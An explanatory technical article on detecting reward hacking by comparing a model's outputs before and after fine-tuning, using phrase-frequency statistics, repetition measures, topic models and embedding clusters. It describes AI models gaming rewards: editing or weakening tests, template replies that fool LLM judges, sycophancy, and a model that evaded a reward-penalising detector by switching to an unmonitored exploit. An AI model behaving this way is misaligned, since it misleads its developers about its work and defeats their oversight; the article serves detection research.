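# Detecting reward exploitation by clustering model outputs after fine-tuning

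## What is reward exploitation, and why search for it without knowing its form?

Reward exploitation is behaviour that earns an AI model a high score in training in a way its designers did not intend and would not approve of. Most researchers call it reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". An exploit is a single shortcut of this kind, such as editing the file of tests that a program has to pass.

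Definitions of reward exploitation differ on whether it includes behaviour outside training. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) includes it, counting any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without completing the task. This wider definition matters in practice because outsiders can test a finished model but rarely see how its developer trained it, so most published figures on reward exploitation measure how often finished models cheat in tests.

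### How fine-tuning produces exploits

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. In its simplest form, developers collect example answers, written by people or by another model, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce similar text. The examples can teach the model exploits even though this procedure computes no reward. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of mild exploits later used exploits that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The models' awareness of being tested may explain some of that result.

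The other common forms use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For open-ended requests, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. For tasks with a checkable result, a program can score the answers by running the tests or comparing the final number with the known answer. Developers also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or classify another model's outputs.

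All of these scores stand in for something the developer cannot measure directly, and training optimises the score. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case in which the whole process is visible. A very small language model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns 1.0 for a correct answer. The reward is deliberately flawed on questions about colour, where the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each earn another 0.1.

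The training algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of answers to one question and gives each answer an advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the rest become less probable. Suppose the model gives eight correct answers, two of which contain "indeed". The rewards are 1.1 twice and 1.0 six times, so the mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. The two answers with "indeed" get an advantage of about +1.7, and the others get about −0.6. The bonus is only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, but when every answer is correct, it is the only difference between them. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales it up, and it determines the whole update. In the training runs, the model did come to use "indeed" and "actually" frequently. This can happen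 without the model understanding the flaw, as long as a few early answers contain the words by chance.

Real reward models have similar flaws by accident, and a few kinds of exploit recur. The examples here are invented.

- **Sycophancy** is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A user writes that he will put his savings into a candle shop with no customers yet, and the model calls the plan brave and well thought out. People tend to like agreement, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score it highly.
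- **Formatting tricks** raise the score through the look of an answer. Someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level and gets a heading, five bullet points and a summary in bold.
- **Template replies** are fixed or nearly fixed wordings that a model gives to many different prompts. A model might answer questions about tax, grief and sourdough alike with "Great question! There are several perspectives to consider", because that opening scores tolerably well everywhere.

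Coding agents have cruder options, such as writing the expected outputs straight into the program or changing the code that does the grading.

### How common it is in late 2026

In early December 2026, several outlets, including TechRadar (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*), reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security firm Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, its reward hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable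 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to account for differences that large.

It is much less clear how far the low rates carry over to other tests. On *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven agents, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Rates varied about as much by task as by model, averaging 82.5% on one family of tasks and 16.3% on another. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses multi-step tool tasks, found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 frontier models. Instructions and teammates' behavior also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and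 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which models must find a hidden string without leaving the permitted scope. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the LLM judge that counted the attempts may have missed some.

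So reward exploitation is common in frontier models, though rare in the best of them on one good set of scenarios, and a percentage means little unless the test is named. It can also make other measurements unreliable. The evaluator METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

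These studies all compared finished models, not one model before and after a fine-tuning run, and they covered kinds of cheating that the testers knew to look for.

### The detection problem

A developer who has just fine-tuned a model is in a better position, because the earlier version is still there to compare with. Take a fixed set of prompts and let both versions answer all of them. The earlier version's answers are the reference outputs. Let an attribute $A$ be any property that an output either has or lacks, such as containing the word "indeed" or agreeing with the user's opinion. The problem is to find an $A$ that meets three conditions:

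1. **It became more common.** The share of outputs with $A$ is higher after fine-tuning than before: $p_{\text{after}}(A) > p_{\text{before}}(A)$.
2. **It raises reward.** An output with $A$ scores higher, on average, than an otherwise identical output without it. This average gain is the reward uplift of $A$.
3. **It is unwanted.** Developers who understood what $A$ is would not choose to reward it.

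The prompts have to be the same for both versions. Otherwise a rise in, say, medical language may only mean that more people asked about their health.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) illustrates these conditions in an experiment where nearly everything could be measured. The experimenters trained models with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Every ten training steps, the model answered 100 evaluation problems twice, and the experimenters measured the share of outputs that belonged to a given family of exploits, were wrong according to the reference answer, and were accepted by the judge. They counted exploitation as having begun when this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value at two evaluations in a row. Measuring the rise from the starting value excludes the judge's initial errors, as condition 1 requires. The judge's acceptance is a proxy for condition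 2, and the wrong answer establishes condition 3. A developer looking for an unknown exploit in ordinary conversation has neither the reference answers nor the predefined exploit families that this method depends on.

Clustering is a way to search for $A$ without naming it. It usually starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. An algorithm then groups outputs with similar representations into clusters. If a cluster holds 2% of the reference outputs and 15% of the new ones, something its members have in common has probably become more frequent, and a person can read a sample to find out what.

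Cluster growth is evidence only for condition 1. Successful training also makes clusters grow, because a model that has learned to solve a type of problem produces more correct solutions of that type, and those solutions deserve their reward. Other clusters grow by accident, for instance when the model picks up a phrase from the example answers even though the phrase never increased its reward. To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure the reward with and without the attribute, and then decide whether the attribute is acceptable. Comparing clusters will not reveal an exploit that was just as common before fine-tuning, however much reward it earns.

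Condition 3 can be hard to judge even when the behaviour is visible. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined eight models' work on twenty coding tasks and found suspicious patterns in eighteen of the tasks. One pattern, looking through the system's package configuration, appeared for every model on a task to repair a broken build. The study interprets this as ordinary engineering, because repairing a build requires inspecting how the system puts it together, but in another task the same commands could be a search for the answer key.

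### Why a list of known exploits is not enough

Most detection in use today is supervised, meaning that someone decides in advance what counts as an exploit. The detector may be a rule, a classifier trained on labelled cases, or an LLM judge told what to look for. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used several such checks on coding agents: tests hidden from the agent, a rule that flags the agent's edits to test files, and LLM judges. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases. Supervised detection is the sensible choice for exploits that someone has already described, and clustering adds little there.

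Training can lead a model to exploits that are not on the list. Ward and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, in which it must combine given integers, each used once, to reach a target. The model writes both a solution and the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes the test. It can therefore replace the test with one that always passes, delete the check that each integer is used only once, or swap in an easier problem. The researchers used a detector that caught every always-passing test but no other exploit, and subtracted reward whenever it fired. The model stopped using always-passing tests and learned instead to delete the check on the integers, which it did in about 26% of its attempts. Anyone relying on the detector could have concluded that the model was not using any exploits.

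The starting model, which had so far trained only on example answers, deleted that check in 1.6% of attempts. Anyone comparing the two versions' outputs could have found the large rise from 1.6% to 26% without a list of what to look for. It is less certain that a clustering algorithm would have found it, because the programs differ by only a few lines.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, conclude that a monitor that is useful early in training may miss bad behavior later. This applies most strongly when the monitor's verdicts feed into the reward. Lists of known exploits also become outdated without this pressure, because they come from past incidents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, derived eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks from earlier cases of reward exploitation.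 These help benchmark designers but can't cover a flaw that no model has yet found. AISI expects that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat.

A list of known kinds of misbehaviour may leave out many cases. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An LLM classifier sorted them into fourteen categories, and the second-largest was the catch-all "other misalignment", applied to 43.1% of reports. This figure is only a rough guide, because the reports are unverified, one report can carry several labels, and most concern misbehaviour in general (only 6.0% were labelled "reward hacking").

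Unsupervised discovery looks for changes in a model's outputs without specifying them in advance. OpenAI's models, for example, developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which nobody would have put on a list of exploits. Researchers can compare words, embeddings of whole answers, or records of an agent's actions, as in Hodoscope, a tool for comparing the behaviour of different agents. They can also compare the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits this activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment and many of them interpretable, so researchers can look for features that have become more active since fine-tuning.

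The two approaches overlap somewhat. Quan and colleagues instructed LLM judges to classify each output as reward hacking or clean, with a probability from 0 to 100, and gave no hint of the type of exploit. A judge with such a broad instruction can catch an exploit nobody has listed, provided that the behaviour is identifiable as cheating from a single transcript. An "indeed" in one answer about a banana doesn't look like cheating, because the habit is visible only across many answers. Simple counting is the easiest way to look for it.

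## Can counts of words and phrases reveal an exploit?

Counting can reveal an exploit that has a fixed wording, like the "indeed" that earned a bonus in answers about colour. The method measures n-gram drift, a change between two sets of outputs in how often short sequences of n words occur ("great question" is a 2-gram). A program can compare all the n-grams, so nobody has to supply a list of suspicious phrases. But fine-tuning changes thousands of frequencies, mostly for harmless reasons, and the counts don't show why any of them changed.

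### How to rank the changes

The procedure has six steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, and collect the same number of answers from each version.
2. Split the answers into words and punctuation marks (tokenising).
3. Count every sequence of one to five words in each set.
4. Divide by the total number of words to get rates.
5. Rank the phrases by the strength of the evidence that their rates differ.
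6. Set a threshold that allows for the number of phrases, and read some of the answers that contain the phrases above it.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared the words of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate and found that the obvious ways to rank words by party difference fail. Ranking by the difference between two rates puts very common words such as "to" and "the" at the top, because their counts fluctuate most. Ranking by the ratio between two rates favours rare words. In speeches about abortion, the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, so it ranked above forms of "baby", which are more informative but had a ratio of only 5.4.

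Their remedy has two parts. Let $y^w$ be the number of times phrase $w$ occurs in a set of outputs and $n$ the number of words in that set. The log-odds ratio, with a correction for rare phrases, is

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y^w_{\text{after}}+\alpha_w}{n_{\text{after}}+\alpha_0-y^w_{\text{after}}-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y^w_{\text{before}}+\alpha_w}{n_{\text{before}}+\alpha_0-y^w_{\text{before}}-\alpha_w}$$

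Here $\alpha_w$ is the prior, a number of imaginary occurrences of $w$ that the formula adds to both sets, and $\alpha_0$ is the total over all phrases. The imaginary occurrences usually come from a large background collection, scaled down, so common phrases get more of them. Adding the same amount to both sides pulls the ratio towards "no change". That matters a lot for a phrase with three real occurrences and hardly at all for one with three thousand. The second part divides by an estimate of the standard deviation:

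$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y^w_{\text{after}}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y^w_{\text{before}}+\alpha_w}}}$$

A high $z$ means the change is large compared with the random fluctuation expected for counts of that size. The ranking can reveal differences that few people would think to look for. The textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* describes its use on 900,000 restaurant reviews. Words especially common in one-star reviews included the predictable "awful" and "rude", but also "we", "us" and "our".

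To see what the prior does, suppose each version of a model has produced a million words, and the background is the two sets pooled and scaled down to 100,000 words.

| Phrase | Count before | Count after | $z$ without prior | $z$ with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it's worth noting" | 40 | 110 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| "of the" | 5,000 | 5,300 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| "copper kettle" | 0 | 3 | undefined | 1.2 |
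| "Great question! There are several" | 0 | 200 | undefined | 9.4 |

For "it's worth noting", the log-odds ratio without the prior is about log(110/40) = 1.01, the standard deviation is √(1/110 + 1/40) = 0.185, and $z$ is about 5.5. The prior barely changes this. For "copper kettle", the ratio without the prior is infinite, so the phrase would top the list after occurring three times by chance. With the prior, its $z$ is 1.2.

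The right cut-off for $z$ depends on how many phrases the program tests. At a cut-off of 1.96, about 5% of phrases whose true rate has not changed will pass by chance, which is 5,000 false alarms in a list of 100,000. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each phrase needs a p-value below 0.0000005, or a $z$ of about 5.0. Only "it's worth noting" and the "Great question!" opening pass. This correction is strict, and a person will read the flagged answers anyway, so it may be more sensible to control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among the flagged phrases) at about 10%.

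The choice of prior matters most for phrases that the original model never used, and a new exploit may well produce such phrases. Monroe and colleagues mention 0.01 for every word as an example of a prior that adds almost no information. With that value, the "Great question!" opening would get a $z$ of only 1.0 despite going from 0 to 200, because the formula treats a count near zero as almost wholly uncertain. Pooling the two sets to form the background avoids this. (It also uses the same data twice, an impurity that Monroe and colleagues admit in their own prior.)

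The formula treats every occurrence as independent, so one answer that repeats a phrase ten times has as much weight as ten answers that use it once. Counting the answers that contain the phrase is safer. Words tied to one subject are also a problem. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses the log-odds $z$ to compare two groups of agent texts. It computes $z$ separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower value, so a word has to stand out on both to rank highly. The same method would transfer easily to different families of prompts.

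Many analysts also delete "stop words" such as "there" and "are" before counting. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared the reasons that clinicians and language models gave for psychiatric diagnoses. It tried sequences of up to three words and settled on single words, with stop words removed, as the most informative. Removing stop words may suit a comparison of vocabulary, but it would hurt a search for template replies, which consist largely of stop words.

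The list should include phrases that became rarer, because some exploits consist of leaving something out. In the arithmetic puzzle of Ward and colleagues, the share of programs without the check on the integers rose from 1.6% to 26%. If there were 1,000 programs from each version and the check always had the same wording, its count would fall from 984 to 740, which gives a $z$ of about −5.9 without the prior. In real programs the wording of the check varies, so $z$ would be closer to zero.

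### Which words rise after preference training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, came close to the ideal comparison. They took two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, one from before training on human preferences (Base) and one from after (Instruct). They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue, and each produced over two million words. They then merged forms such as "delve" and "delves", compared how often each version used each word, and kept the words with a statistically significant difference.

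The adjective "nuanced" had the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. "Underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. The top twenty also included "radar", "theanine" (a substance in tea) and "flake". Juzek and Ward traced "radar" to several abstracts about radar, where Instruct repeated the word in its continuation and Base did not.

Ranking by percentage increase can be expected to produce false leads like these, because many of the top entries occur only once in Base's output. With the prior from the invented example, the log-odds formula gives a $z$ of roughly 10 for "underscore", 6 for "nuanced", 3.6 for "radar" and 3 for "theanine". These values are rough because the counts have to be inferred from rounded rates. The threshold of 5.0 would have kept "underscore" and "nuanced", which people associate with chatbots, and dropped the other two.

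A rise between Base and Instruct doesn't show that human preferences caused it, because Instruct had also been through instruction tuning and safety training. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found hints of a link to human feedback. In the later paper, they tested the link directly by generating pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the rising words and one with few, and asking people recruited online which they preferred. After exclusions, 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the rising words.

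That preference is small, but optimisation can amplify it if it is consistent. However, in pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison and suggest that the word may have become conspicuous. "Nuanced" had the largest percentage rise, but these raters apparently did not like it, so a position at the top of the list is poor evidence of reward uplift.

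Whether this overuse is unwanted is also debatable. Juzek and Ward point out that the raters who train models and the readers who complain about "delve" are different groups. The raters may have thought these words were good scientific English.

### OpenAI's goblins

In one well-documented case, developers traced a model's use of a word to a particular reward. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue them for some months.

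The count confirmed a hunch; nobody discovered the goblins by ranking the whole vocabulary. It's unclear whether a blind ranking would have found them, because the percentages don't show how common the word was before the rise. A rise of 175% is the same ratio as the rise from 40 to 110 in the invented example. If "goblin" had started at 40 occurrences per million words, a million words from each version would have been enough to pass the threshold of 5.0. If it had started at one per million, it would have needed about 33 million words from each version, and "gremlin", at the same starting rate, would have needed about 240 million. OpenAI has that much traffic, but a developer with a few thousand test prompts does not. However, live traffic lacks the control that fixed prompts provide.

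The mentions of creatures became hard to ignore with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". In its second analysis, OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality setting, a feature that let users choose the model's manner. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT. The model was instructed to use playful language in this setting, which explains some of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

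OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This is much better evidence of exploitation than a rising count, because it compares answers within a task and measures the reward itself. But it doesn't quite isolate the word's effect on the reward. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, which the reward may also have favoured. Scoring the same answer with and without the word would be a cleaner test. The share of datasets also doesn't show how large the reward uplift is.

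The reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, but the tic spread beyond it. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes the wider spread to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some rewarded answers happen to contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Some of the model's answers then become examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learns the tic from them without the original reward. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many with "goblin" or "gremlin".

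This loop complicates any comparison of outputs before and after one training run. The earlier version may already overuse the word, or the word may become more common in a run whose own reward doesn't depend on it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its mentions of creatures rose again because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The company had by then retired Nerdy, removed the reward signal and begun filtering creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to add an instruction to suppress those words.

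Further searching turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words. "Frog" was mostly a false lead, because most of its uses were legitimate. Someone had to check the contexts, because a count doesn't separate a frog in an answer about ponds from a frog in a metaphor about databases.

### Template replies

Counting works best when whole answers repeat. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across a severe case by accident while training a model on questions with known answers. An LLM judge decided whether each reply matched the reference. The training collapsed, and replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). They consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

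Other judges had the same weakness to varying degrees. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the failed run, accepted the bare reply "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that giving the same reply to every prompt could win 86.5% of the time on a popular benchmark with an LLM judge, though constant replies that were merely persuasive won less than 1%.

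An exploit like "Solution" would be at the top of any phrase ranking, and a graph of reply length would reveal the collapse even sooner. Less extreme templates leave most of the answer free and fix only an opening or a closing, such as the "I hope it is correct" of the open model Tulu-3. Four measures help to detect repetition without knowing the wording:

- The share of near-duplicates is the fraction of answers that closely match an answer to a different prompt. A program can compare the sets of five-word sequences in two answers and call them near-duplicates if, say, 80% of the sequences in the combined set occur in both.
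- The distinct n-gram rate is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. If a model gives the same 12-word reply to 100 prompts, there are 1,100 two-word sequences but only 11 different ones, so the rate is 0.01.
- The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after ordinary file compression. Compression replaces repeated passages with short references, so a higher ratio means more repetition.
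- Repeated syntactic patterns show up when a program replaces each word with its part of speech and counts the resulting sequences. "What a brave plan" and "What a clever idea" then become the same pattern.

The distinct n-gram rate and the compression ratio both depend on the amount of text, because longer texts tend to repeat more words and phrases, so comparisons between the two versions should use equal amounts of text. All four measures can miss a template whose wording keeps changing.

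Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied such templates in the reasoning of AI agents during reinforcement learning. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. The study found that entropy can stay high while the reasoning stops depending on the prompt, a failure it calls template collapse. The total variety of the reasoning $Z$ over prompts $X$ splits into two parts:

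$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The term $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies across several attempts at one prompt, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much can be inferred from the reasoning about which prompt it came from. Under template collapse, $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high while $I(X;Z)$ falls towards zero.

To detect this, the researchers scored each piece of reasoning against every prompt in a batch and recorded how often the prompt that produced it gave it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, the success rate under complete collapse is 1 in 64, or 1.56%. A related measure had only a moderate correlation (0.39) with the agents' final performance, but the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

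They propose that a template can spread because the reward has too little influence, which is almost the opposite of exploitation. When all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the model learns little from the reward. Other terms in the training objective, which keep the model varied and close to its starting point, still act equally on every prompt and gradually erase the differences between its responses to different prompts. "Solution", by contrast, spread because the judge rewarded it. The outputs alone may look much the same in both cases, so someone still has to examine the rewards.

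### Language drift without an exploit

Wording can also change a great deal while a model earns its reward honestly. This is especially likely when a program checks only the final answer, as is common in training on mathematics. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse why. If $x$ is a question, $z$ the model's written reasoning and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward on that question is the probability of reaching $y$:

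$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The reasoning affects the reward only through the final answer $y$, so wordings that lead to $y$ equally often earn the same reward. A proof shows that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language, while training on example answers does set one.

To see whether drift happens in practice, they trained three small models on school arithmetic, using both reinforcement learning and example answers. They measured drift by how legible the reasoning was, not by counting phrases. Other models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed where it was heading. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on examples, while for Qwen there was almost no difference.

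In the sample answers, two Llama models were asked how many DVDs a man sold, and both correctly answered 7. The model trained on examples wrote that his first three customers bought three DVDs, then continued through the rest to the total. The other model, after reinforcement learning, wrote "The number of customers who bought 1 DVD each is 3" and used "the total number of" repeatedly. If that habit is general, a phrase count comparing the two models would rank "the total number of" high even though no exploit caused it.

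Qwen's results show a different innocent change. Before training, the model kept writing after it answered, inventing further questions and answering them until it hit the length limit. The scoring program read the last answer, so the model got credit for only 20% of problems. In another 41%, its first answer was correct but the text that followed made the program mark it wrong. After reinforcement learning the model scored 79%, so about two-thirds of the gain could come from learning to stop.

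Phrase counts would shift enormously here, because all the invented questions vanish from the outputs. The change also raises reward substantially, so it meets the first two conditions for exploitation, but it fails the third because a developer would want the model to stop inventing questions. Qwen was also the model whose reasoning stayed as legible as after training on examples, so a large drift in counts need not mean that the language has become strange.

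Developers probably can't filter out innocent drift with a fixed list of phrases to ignore. Sullivan and Koller had Llama and Gemma models read the reasoning of models of the same type, trained in the same way but from different random seeds. Models trained by reinforcement learning understood one another less well than models trained on examples, which suggests that each reinforcement learning run drifted in its own direction. The study used one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

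### Why paraphrase defeats phrase counts

The opposite failure, a real exploit that leaves the counts nearly unchanged, is more serious for safety. Suppose that each version of a model answers 10,000 prompts, and that answers opening with flattery rise from 500 to 3,000. If the flattery always has the same wording, its $z$ without the prior is about 37, far above the threshold of 5.0. If the model instead spreads the flattery evenly over 250 wordings, such as "What a brave plan" and "I admire your conviction", each wording rises from 2 occurrences to 12. The ratio is still six, but each $z$ is only about 2.3, so no phrase is significant even though the change affects a quarter of all answers.

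Real paraphrases overlap more than this, so the counts of single words such as "brave" might still rise enough to notice. Merging related forms, as Juzek and Ward did with "delve" and "delves", recovers a little more of the signal. But it would not combine "brave" with "conviction", just as counting "goblin" misses mentions of raccoons. Adding up the counts of all 250 wordings would restore the $z$ of 37, but we would need to know already that they belonged together.

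## How do topic models and embedding clusters expose a change in behaviour?

Topic models and embedding clusters group outputs that express similar things in different words, so a developer can count 250 wordings of the same flattery together without knowing in advance that they are related. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, while clustering groups whole outputs by their embeddings.

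In an invented example, a developer gives the same 2,000 prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning and sorts the 4,000 outputs into 40 clusters. One cluster has 30 outputs from the earlier version and 120 from the later one, and most of them praise a plan the user described.

### Topic models

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known topic model, usually called LDA. It describes each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a distribution over words, meaning a probability for every word in the vocabulary. LDA assumes that a text arises as follows:

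1. Draw the text's mixture of topics, for example 70% money and 30% praise.
2. For each word position, draw one topic from the mixture.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution.

The probability of word $w$ at any position in text $d$ is therefore

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the text and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of the word under that topic. If "brave" has a probability of 0.01 under praise and 0.0001 under money, its probability in this text is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.0001, or about 0.003.

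Real texts have no topic labels, so the program searches for topics and mixtures that make the observed words probable. The analyst chooses the number of topics beforehand and afterwards names each one from its most probable words. To compare two versions of a model, the developer can fit LDA to all 4,000 outputs together and average each topic's share over the 2,000 outputs from each version.

Ordinary clustering usually puts the whole of an output in one cluster, while LDA can describe an answer as nine parts tax advice and one part flattery. But LDA learns which words belong together only from their appearance in the same texts. "What a brave plan" and "I admire your conviction" may never occur in the same answer, because an answer needs only one such opening, so LDA has little evidence for putting "brave" and "conviction" in one topic. LDA also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish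 "You are right and I was wrong" from "I was right and you are wrong", although the first gives in to the user and the second stands firm.

The usual preparation of texts for topic models can remove the evidence of an exploit. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, prepared two of his three test collections by removing punctuation and stop words, reducing words to their dictionary forms and dropping texts of fewer than five words. These steps are reasonable for finding subjects in news, but in model outputs they would delete the bullets and bold type of a formatting trick, along with the stop words that make up much of a template reply. They would also drop every bare "Solution" reply from the failed training run of Zhao and colleagues. A developer looking for exploits should keep all of this, and could replace each heading or bullet with a made-up word that the program can count.

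### From outputs to clusters

Embeddings largely avoid the problem with "brave" and "conviction", because the embedding model has already learned from other text that the two phrases have related meanings. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Summarise each output in a line or two, if the outputs are long or full of irrelevant detail.
2. Embed each output or summary, which gives a list of perhaps a thousand numbers.
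3. Reduce each list to a few numbers.
4. Cluster the outputs of both versions together, without telling the algorithm which version produced which.
5. Label each cluster.
6. Compare the two versions' shares of each cluster.

Grootendorst's tool, BERTopic, covers steps 2 to 5. He explains that step 3 reduces the number of dimensions because, in high-dimensional spaces, the nearest point is almost as far away as the farthest, so closeness means little. BERTopic does this with UMAP, which tries to preserve both the local and the overall arrangement of the points. *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025), which studied Belgians' accounts of their daily lives, reduced the embeddings from 1,024 numbers to five. The reduction loses some information, which could include a slight difference in how a model answers.

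There are two common algorithms for step 4. The older one, k-means, needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres, assigns each output to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its outputs, and repeats the assigning and moving until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the outputs $x_i$ and the centres $\mu_{c(i)}$ of their clusters:

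$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

The method works best when clusters are roughly round and similar in spread. It also puts every output in a cluster, even very odd ones.

HDBSCAN instead groups points that lie in dense regions separated by sparse ones. Clusters can have any shape, and the algorithm determines how many there are. It labels outputs that fit no cluster as noise. The user sets the minimum cluster size.

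For step 5, BERTopic scores how characteristic each term $t$ is of each cluster $c$:

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the term's count in the cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is its count in all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose $A$ is 10,000, and the growing cluster contains 90 of the 100 uses of "brave" and 750 of the 20,000 uses of "the". "Brave" scores 90 × log(101), about 415, and "the" scores 750 × log(1.5), about 304. "Brave" ranks higher because its uses are concentrated in the cluster, even though "the" appears there about eight times as often.

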